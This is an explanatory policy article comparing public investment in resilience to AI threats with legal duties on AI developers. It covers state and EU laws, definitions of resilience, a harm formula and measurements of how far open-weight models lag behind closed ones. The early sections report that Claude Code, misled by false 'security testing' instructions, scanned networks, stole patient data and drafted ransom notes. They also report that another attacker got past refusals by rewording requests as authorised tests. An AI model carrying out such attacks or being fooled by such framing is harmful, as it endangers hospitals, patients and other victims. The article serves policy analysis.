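# Government investment in resilience to AI threats, compared with regulation of AI developers

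## Two ways for governments to reduce harm from AI

Governments have two broad ways to reduce the harm that people do with artificial intelligence (AI), or that AI systems might do on their own. The first is developer regulation, which places legal duties or limits on those who build or release AI models. The second is to strengthen the systems that society relies on, such as hospitals, banks, widely used software and public health laboratories, so that attacks fail more often and do less damage when they succeed. This second approach builds what people in AI policy call "resilience", roughly a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. A government can do both, but people disagree about how much each can achieve and where to direct new legislation and spending.

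### One extortion campaign, from both ends

The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, says the company caught a customer using Claude Code to steal data and blackmail the owners. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. The operation may have hit 17 or more organisations in about a month, including government bodies, emergency services and healthcare providers. The stolen files included patient information. Anthropic withheld the victims' names.

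The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as security testing under contract. Claude Code then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff log in from outside, and identified the vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it gathered passwords and copied out records, and it helped disguise malicious programs as ordinary Microsoft tools. It read the victims' financial files to work out what each could pay, and drafted ransom notes that demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin within two or three days. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than locking the victims' computers as most ransomware does.

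Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a filter for this kind of activity, and gave technical details to partners who might face the same attacker. As the developer, it could cut off the attacker's use of the tool against every target at once, which no hospital could have done for the other victims. A strict rule might have led to an earlier ban, for instance by requiring Anthropic to monitor for attacks on networks, or to check who its customers were before giving them an agent that could carry one out. But the ban came after the thefts, and it did not stop the criminal from switching to another company's model.

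Spending on the victims' defences would have affected other parts of the attack. Anthropic described the break-ins only in outline, but later cases are better documented. In 2026 the security firm CloudSEK found a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang had left open to the internet, with the notes for an AI agent on it. According to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), every confirmed break-in began with a leaked password, a default password or a missing software patch. The attacker's more ambitious efforts, including a scan of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw, produced no confirmed result. The gateways that let the attacker in did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute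 Intrusions* (2026) describes another group that targeted an estimated 62 organisations. At one of them, a single reused password gave access to the gateway, the servers, the backups and the security software.

A hospital with some money and a competent technician can fix these faults, but they are only part of the problem. One of the Rhysida affiliate's targets, a Brazilian court, required a second proof of identity, and the attacker encountered this check when trying an employee's password. Files from the court leaked anyway, and CloudSEK thinks the most likely route was through this same attacker.

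Hospitals can also pay for the ability to keep working after a cyberattack. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) urges them to plan for 30 days or longer without their networks, and to have clinicians work out, for example, how to diagnose a stroke when the archive of scans is down or treat a cancer patient when the radiotherapy machines are. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Whatever caused that incident, continuity planning is meant for disruptions like these. Journal of AHIMA's *AI Agents Are Changing Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Organizations* cites earlier research on ransomware in general, which found that 44.4% of the attacks on healthcare that researchers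 identified disrupted care, and that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38% among patients who were already there when an attack struck.

In the Claude Code campaign, a continuity plan would have done little because the attacker copied files and left the systems usable. Stronger logins and tighter limits on access to patient records would have been better purchases. A hospital's defenses protect only that hospital, whereas Anthropic's ban covered every victim. But those defenses work whether the attacker uses Claude, another model, or no AI.

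### Models, safeguards and diffusion

Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic runs it on computers the company controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so Anthropic can watch for abuse and close accounts. Safeguards are measures in or around a model that are meant to stop harmful use. They include this monitoring, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and training that makes the model refuse certain requests.

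Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot then cut off someone who misuses the model by closing their account.

Capabilities that only frontier models have this year tend to appear later in other developers' models, some of them open-weight. This spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users is called diffusion. It matters to the choice between the two approaches because regulating a handful of frontier companies controls a capability only while no one else has it.

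Attackers do not always need to wait for AI capabilities to spread. The Hacker News described a group that used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many of them. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to a more compliant model. This took some effort, but it got past the safeguard. AI agents are also doing more of the work in attacks. CyberScoop reported that in June 2026 the security firm Sysdig found what it considered the first ransomware attack in which an AI agent managed the operation from the first survey of the target to the ransom note, although the agent did not complete every step itself.

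### What the law asks of developers in December 2026

In the United States, individual states have regulated AI developers, while the federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. The European Union has a single law for all its members.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
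| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Document the model and its training data; for the models with the greatest risks, also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
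| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal safety teams and controls, outside audits, board oversight | Signed 29 September 2026; teams and auditors due by 31 December |

Under the state laws, a safety framework is a document that a company writes to explain how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the ones it finds. New York and California require companies to publish their frameworks and meet prompt reporting requirements. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and its law is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

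The European Commission has much stronger tools. It can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself, restrict the model's access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

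At the other extreme, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. As the headline of Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests, the accord is not legally binding, though it leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The deadlines have since become more definite. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

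An earlier federal step combined both approaches. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which gives the government early access to them. The framework is confidential, and in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) policy advocates asked the president to publish it. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the order also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and ways to fix them. This work builds resilience because repairing a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, helps protect the hospital whichever AI model an attacker uses.

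The state laws may not last in their present form. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes a federal proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. As of July 2026, the plan was still only a proposal.

Most of these duties concern disclosure, reporting and checking. None of the American measures requires a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model. The state laws probably would not have covered the extortion campaign of 2025, even if they had been in force. California's statute defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Seventeen ransoms of $500,000 come to $8.5 million. Crime on that scale falls well below these thresholds, even when it involves patients' records, so the strongest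 case for such laws must rest on larger dangers.

### How resilience entered the debate

In August 2023, the term "resilience" still covered rules for AI developers. That month, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, published a briefing for the UK government. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) judged the country "inadequately resilient" and recommended that the government act at three stages: when a company designs and trains a model, when people start to use it, and as its use spreads through society over the longer term. It also recommended that the government deal with a risk as close to its source as possible at each stage.

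Janjeva and colleagues directed many of their recommendations at AI developers. They proposed that developers report more about their models to regulators, that government and industry design pre-release assessments, and that ministers explore licensing, registration and legal liability. Some of their other proposals applied outside AI companies, such as systematically collecting incidents and setting "red lines" to keep autonomous agents out of functions like the power supply. But they argued that if general-purpose models kept improving quickly, it might be impossible to foresee every harm in every sector that used them. Rules that applied only where AI was used, such as in hospitals or power stations, would then miss some harms, so the government also needed measures early in a model's life.

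Three years later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) started from the same rapid progress but had the opposite emphasis. It announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and set out the lab's view of the field. The paper sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. It argues that many heads of AI companies accept the power but overlook the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slower progress in AI as the main way to keep people safe. Others, it says, see the obstacles clearly but treat today's institutions as fixed and try to shield them from the technology. The paper calls the position of taking both seriously the "missing quadrant"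 and finds few people who hold it.

They argue for resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Society therefore needs more protection, they argue, than it can get from keeping such models out of the wrong hands and from alignment, which means making a model pursue the aims its makers intend. They call for "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central.

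The claim that resilience is neglected comes from people who were founding an organisation to work on it, and whether it is fair depends on which spending is counted. None of the five measures in the table pays for anything at a hospital. But hospitals, banks and health departments were spending on security and emergencies long before anyone called it resilience to AI, and much of that spending would help against the attacks described above.

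Most advocates of resilience want it alongside some rules for developers. Janjeva and colleagues did, and Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment as one part of the portfolio and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. A minority want resilience to largely replace developer regulation because they think such rules burden useful products while determined attackers get round them. US federal policy in 2026 has come close to that position in practice, with a clearinghouse for software flaws, voluntary terms for companies and a proposal to override state laws. CGTN quoted David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". But a disclosure law costs the state that passes it very little, so repealing one would free almost no money for hospitals, and those who want to replace it with resilience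 would still have to find the funds.

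## What resilience means and which policies count

Adding up what governments spend on resilience requires first deciding what the word covers. Researchers have defined it in at least two ways.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as any adjustment to the rest of society that lowers the expected harm from a given set of AI capabilities at a given level of spread. Resilience is a society's capacity to keep making such adjustments. For example, a hospital adapts when it starts asking staff who log in remotely for a second proof of identity. Its resilience lies partly in having a technician who noticed the weakness in the login system and a budget to pay for the fix.

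The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader definition of resilience, which covers resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to harm. Requiring a second proof of identity helps a hospital resist a cyber attack. Dividing its network into sealed sections helps it absorb the attack, because an intruder in one section cannot easily reach the others. Backups stored offline help it recover. Hospitals can adapt afterwards, for example by reporting the attack to a body that can warn other hospitals.

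The definitions differ on how resilient a hospital is if it has excellent backups but never changes anything. It has some resilience under the broader definition because it can recover, but very little under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, because attackers may learn to destroy the backups and nobody at the hospital would respond in time. The broader definition suits a discussion of public spending better, since a vaccine stockpile or a spare generator ought to count. Adaptation is clearer in its narrower sense of a change made outside AI models that lowers the harm expected from capabilities people already have.

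Research on natural disasters used the term "resilience" long before AI policy did, but inconsistently. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that writers treat resilience as a capacity, a process or an outcome. Their framework separates a society's vulnerability (the background conditions that expose it to harm) from its coping capacity, which it needs just after a shock, and its adaptive capacity, which works over years. They also point out that coping and adapting can conflict, because coping preserves a system and adapting may require replacing it. For example, a hospital that spends its whole budget on restoring an old network faster improves its coping capacity but delays replacing the network.

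Trade journalists and software vendors use "AI resilience" differently. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that UK searches for the term rose 4,500% in a year, and that more than 50 experts could not entirely agree on its meaning. Backup teams use it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has deleted something. Security teams think of agents as a new kind of user whose access they must control, and governance teams think of proof for regulators. Much of this concerns whether a company's own AI products work reliably, which is different from resilience to AI threats. A bank with very reliable AI agents can still lose its customers' money to a criminal who uses someone else's model. The two meanings overlap when a hospital or power company hands essential work to an AI agent, because the public loses the service if the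 agent fails.

### The chain from a model to a loss

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. A company develops a general-purpose model that can write such messages. The model becomes available to many people, including a criminal, who uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one message works and the criminal gets into sensitive files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, the state copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die.

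Developers can intervene at the first two links. During development, a company can leave out a dangerous capability or train the model to resist attempts to bypass its refusals. To limit diffusion, it can release the model in stages, keep it on its own servers, or close the accounts of customers who break its terms, as Anthropic did when it banned the extortionist who used Claude Code. Companies do many of these things voluntarily, and developer regulation makes some of them compulsory. The disclosure laws in California and New York act on the same links less directly.

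Adaptation covers the other three links, and Bernardi and colleagues name one type of measure for each.

*Avoidance* makes harmful use less likely. The arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder for the criminal to find. Governments can also threaten punishment. Prosecution happens after the crime, but the paper classes it as avoidance because its main purpose here is to deter future criminals.

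*Defence* makes harmful use less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise phishing, and it can install tools that flag suspicious messages. It can also restrict its most sensitive files to very few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

*Remedy* reduces the damage after the attack has succeeded. The manufacturer could plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief is selling. A government could make it less attractive for the firm's engineers to work for the foreign state, since blueprints are often of little use without people who know how to apply them. For an ordinary financial scam, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, suggests insurance or a compensation scheme that returns some of the victim's money.

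Whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy depends on which event the analyst picks as the initial harm. Dividing a hospital's network into sections is a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, because the intruder is already inside, but a defence if it is the theft of patient records. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise choosing a particular use, harm or impact first and working out the other links from there. The term "use" also doesn't fit some AI accidents, because a system that has escaped human control may have no user.

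### The three-step cycle

Attackers and models change, so a society has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a cycle with three steps, and they define resilience as the capacity to carry it out:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure whether they work.

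The results of the third step feed back into the first. In one example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected that AI tools for finding software flaws would become widespread, and invested early in protecting infrastructure from attacks using them.

For the first step, governments need information from several stages of a model's development and use. Reports on the computing power companies use for training can show where new capabilities are likely to appear, and tests before release show what a model can do. Usage figures show who relies on the model and for what, and incident reports record the harm. AI developers hold much of this information.

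The second step may require inventing a response, as engineers invented airbags for cars. It also means estimating how much the response would cost and whether any beneficial uses would be lost. At the third step, the obstacles are more often institutional. People may not know that a measure exists, the organisation responsible may lack staff or money, or countries may fail to coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. A cycle that slow would be of little use with AI, which changes every few months.

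Measuring results is probably the weakest part of the cycle currently. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms that involve AI, and their examples draw on precedents from before AI. When Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia using public data, they could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody had defined "enough". They could still identify likely gaps, such as emergency health stockpiles and checks on people who buy chemical or biological materials. An inventory of stockpiles and plans measures preparation, but a government would also need to know whether that preparation reduces losses.

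### Expected harm as a product of four numbers

A simple formula shows how the different measures combine. It is a simplification for illustration, and Bernardi and colleagues do not use it:

**Expected harm = N × u × h × I**

N is the number of actors who have the capability, u is the chance that each attempts harm in a given year, h is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and I is the average loss from a successful attempt.

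Suppose that one million people have access to a model that can run extortion campaigns, and that one in 10,000 tries it in a year. That makes 100 attempts. If one attempt in five succeeds and each success costs £5 million, the expected harm is:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × £5 million = £100 million a year

Suppose better logins halve the chance of success to 0.1, and better backups and continuity plans cut the average loss to £3 million. Ten attempts succeed instead of 20, and the expected harm falls to £30 million. The government and the victims could spend up to £70 million a year on these measures before they cost more than they saved. A government relying on controls on developers alone would have to cut the number of people with the capability from one million to 300,000 to get the same reduction.

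Controls on development and diffusion mainly reduce N, avoidance reduces u, defence reduces h and remedy reduces I. Because the four numbers multiply, a 70% cut from defence and remedy remains a 70% cut however many people have the capability. But the remaining loss grows with N. With ten million people it would be £300 million, three times what it was before anyone improved the defences.

Researchers have used similar formulas for real forecasts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, built from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Counting attempts is more realistic than assuming each attacker tries only once, because one criminal can attack many organisations, as the Claude Code extortionist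 appears to have done.

The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, and all four factors contributed. For one model, nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor. Their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than for the probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the invented figures above are even less suitable for that purpose.

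*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sums a similar product over several routes of attack. It includes a term for how the developer releases the model, so the calculation accounts for both the release decision and the victim's defences.

Multiplying the factors also hides how they affect one another. A criminal who finds hospitals well protected may give up, which lowers u as well as h, or may attack schools instead, which only moves some of the harm. An average loss also hides how the losses are distributed. Twenty thefts of £5 million and one disaster of £100 million have the same expected harm, but insurers and emergency services would have to prepare for them very differently.

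### Cases that test the definition

Policies can be classified by what they change. A policy that changes an AI model, or who can get one, acts on the first two links of the chain. Adaptation lowers the harm by changing something else in society. Several common proposals are hard to classify, mainly because they only supply information or combine the two approaches.

**Screening by DNA suppliers.** Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. This leaves AI models alone and makes it harder for someone to carry out a biological attack that a model helped to plan. It is therefore adaptation, and specifically avoidance, since it keeps a necessary material from the attacker. Bengio and colleagues also list it as a resilience measure, under "resist". It remains so when the law makes it compulsory. (How many dangerous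 orders the screening catches is a separate matter.)

**Security duties on hospitals.** A law that requires hospitals to secure their networks is regulation, but of the possible victim rather than the AI developer. Most such duties are defences, though a requirement to keep offline backups is a remedy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the UK government is exploring changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would better protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks. Such a duty may need funding, because a hospital that must replace old equipment has to pay for it.

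**Incident reports from developers.** A legal duty to report serious incidents is developer regulation, because it falls on the company that builds the model. A report helps only if someone acts on it. If an agency learns from a report that AI agents are breaking into a certain kind of gateway, and hospitals then fix theirs, that is adaptation. A regulator could also respond to a report by demanding changes to the model. Bengio and colleagues mention the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents, as a possible source of evidence for resilience. In February 2026 they thought it was too early to judge the code's effect.

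**Public testing of models.** *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament about the UK's resilience, groups independent testing by the country's AI Security Institute with stronger cyber defences. The minister argued that the government cannot rely solely on companies to assess their own systems. Testing fits the first step of the adaptation cycle, so it adds to a society's capacity. After a test, a developer might delay a model because of a bad result, which limits diffusion, or a government might warn banks to expect a new kind of fraud, which adds to capacity.

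**Defender-first access** means that a developer gives a new capability to trusted defenders before releasing it widely. Delaying access for everyone else controls diffusion, and the repairs that defenders make in the meantime are adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. The policy fails if defenders lack the staff to act on what the model finds. In two UK government pilots, frontier AI helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office. That work counts as adaptation whether or not the government had the models before attackers did.

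**Support for displaced workers.** If AI takes over someone's job, unemployment insurance reduces the harm without changing any model. Bernardi and colleagues observe that compensation could in principle exceed the lost income. Bengio and colleagues apply their four functions to the labour market, where unemployment insurance helps absorb the shock and retraining helps workers recover. Support for displaced workers therefore qualifies as resilience under both definitions. The formula above suits it badly, though, because the formula deals with attackers who might fail, and an employer who lawfully automates a job is not an attacker.

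Including workers' benefits makes the category very large. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, such as building flood defences, and cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. An equivalent percentage for AI would depend heavily on whether it included unemployment benefits. Anyone who reports that a government spends too little or a great deal on resilience should therefore list what the total includes.

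### Who has to act, and by what means

Policies on AI threats differ in whether they target AI developers or others, and in whether the government imposes a duty or spends money. Current policies and some proposals cover all four combinations. People sometimes describe the choice as regulation against investment, which treats these two separate questions as one.

| | Legal duty | Public spending |
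|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at AI developers and their models** | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | £120 million more for the UK AI Security Institute to test models and develop standards |
| **Aimed at the rest of society** | Secure hospital networks, screen DNA orders | £70 million for a UK centre that finds flaws in critical infrastructure, £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |

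The spending figures come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Developer regulation, as defined earlier, appears only in the top left cell. Resilience covers the whole bottom row, and public testing and incident reports in the top row also contribute to it.

Developers can also help build resilience without being legally required to. The same UK package includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts Gandhi and colleagues' framework to measure what individual companies contribute to society's resilience against risks from AI agents.

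DNA screening shows that a government can pursue one measure by several means. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening in the United States began as a voluntary industry practice and was later taken up by presidents and Congress. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that works through research grants. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years. A grant holder who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

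Privately funded laboratories fall outside that policy, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would close the gap by making screening a legal duty. One of them, S. 3741, would direct the commerce secretary to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). British ministers are also considering a legal requirement, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). A statute could require the same check on an order as a grant condition, but it would cover more buyers, and a later president could not revise it alone.

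Resilience policies can also place duties on companies that make ordinary software. For years Britain has relied on voluntary codes to persuade vendors to make their products secure. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government promised to consult on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a breach. Many software companies would probably dislike a liability rule, and it would not restrict AI models as such. A politician who prefers resilience because it avoids regulation would have to oppose the rule, or explain why software companies should carry a burden that AI developers should not.

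The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may end up covering both groups. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October 2026 as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets a new clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If Smith is right, the bill would regulate AI developers more intrusively than the American disclosure laws do, even though its title refers to resilience.

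## The argument that controls on developers lose force as AI spreads

Rules for a handful of frontier companies control a capability only until it spreads, and many supporters of resilience expect that to happen quickly. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Once one company has built a model with a given capability, it gets cheaper for others to build one.
2. Other developers soon match it, and some of them publish the weights.
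3. Safeguards sometimes fail, and people who download a model can remove them.
4. No government has power over every developer.

They conclude that controls on developers delay harmful access but don't prevent it. Bernardi and colleagues add that controls on development and diffusion become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they hinder useful applications as well as harmful ones. People in AI policy use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, for policies that try to limit how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability.

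### The falling cost of a given capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. Frontier models cost more to train every year. The first model to reach a given capability may also be extremely expensive, but the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A regulator can therefore follow the frontier by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to keep a fixed capability away from terrorists it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because soil contains traces of it.

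*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the richest developers get more out of their own budgets. If a new method cuts training costs tenfold, a capability that cost $100 million now costs $10 million, so many more organisations can afford it. But a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $1 billion before. Old capabilities can therefore spread widely while the leaders stay ahead.

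Data from Epoch AI, a research group, illustrate the access effect. Epoch combines results from many standard tests into one index and estimates the computation used to train each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released 21 months later, scored 133 with less than a sixth of the computation. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, then less than six months old. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold in California's law. A law with a fixed threshold like this one will miss more and more of the models that have a given capability.

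Computation is only part of the cost of a model, since a developer also pays for staff and for failed experiments. But running costs have also fallen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack against a company's network, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the price of one long attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19, though it didn't get as far into the network. Some of this difference comes from what each company chooses to charge. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

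### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually express the lag as the age of the closed model that an open-weight model matches. Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it. The average lag is four months, or six if the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher than the leading model's.

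The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

**p = σ(θ − δ)**

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks and then compares abilities over time. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, a gap that large means DeepSeek's model would succeed roughly one time in 15.

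AISI compares models directly, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Other work, such as Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), focuses on particular skills or recent releases.

| Date of result | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best available, from January 2023 | Broad mix | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
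| May 2026 | Best available, from January 2026 | Broad mix | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models generally | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
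| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Earlier frontier scores | 177 days | Raschka |

The choice of test explains much of the variation. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI found eight. The model scored 90% on a public set of graduate science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% against 78% on a software test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch also points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, which makes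 the true gap larger than the measured one.

The lag can also be larger on the hardest tasks. The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) by UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the weak results on hard tasks to a White House adviser's accusation that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's models, or trained its own model on their outputs. If followers keep up this way, the leaders could slow them by making distillation harder.

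That weakness didn't last long. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the next Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three harder simulated networks as a Claude model from June. AISI had found a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. Epoch's broad average lag rose slightly, from three months to four. So the premise that others soon match a new capability is well supported, but there is no clear evidence that the lag is shrinking toward zero.

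### Safeguards and governments' reach

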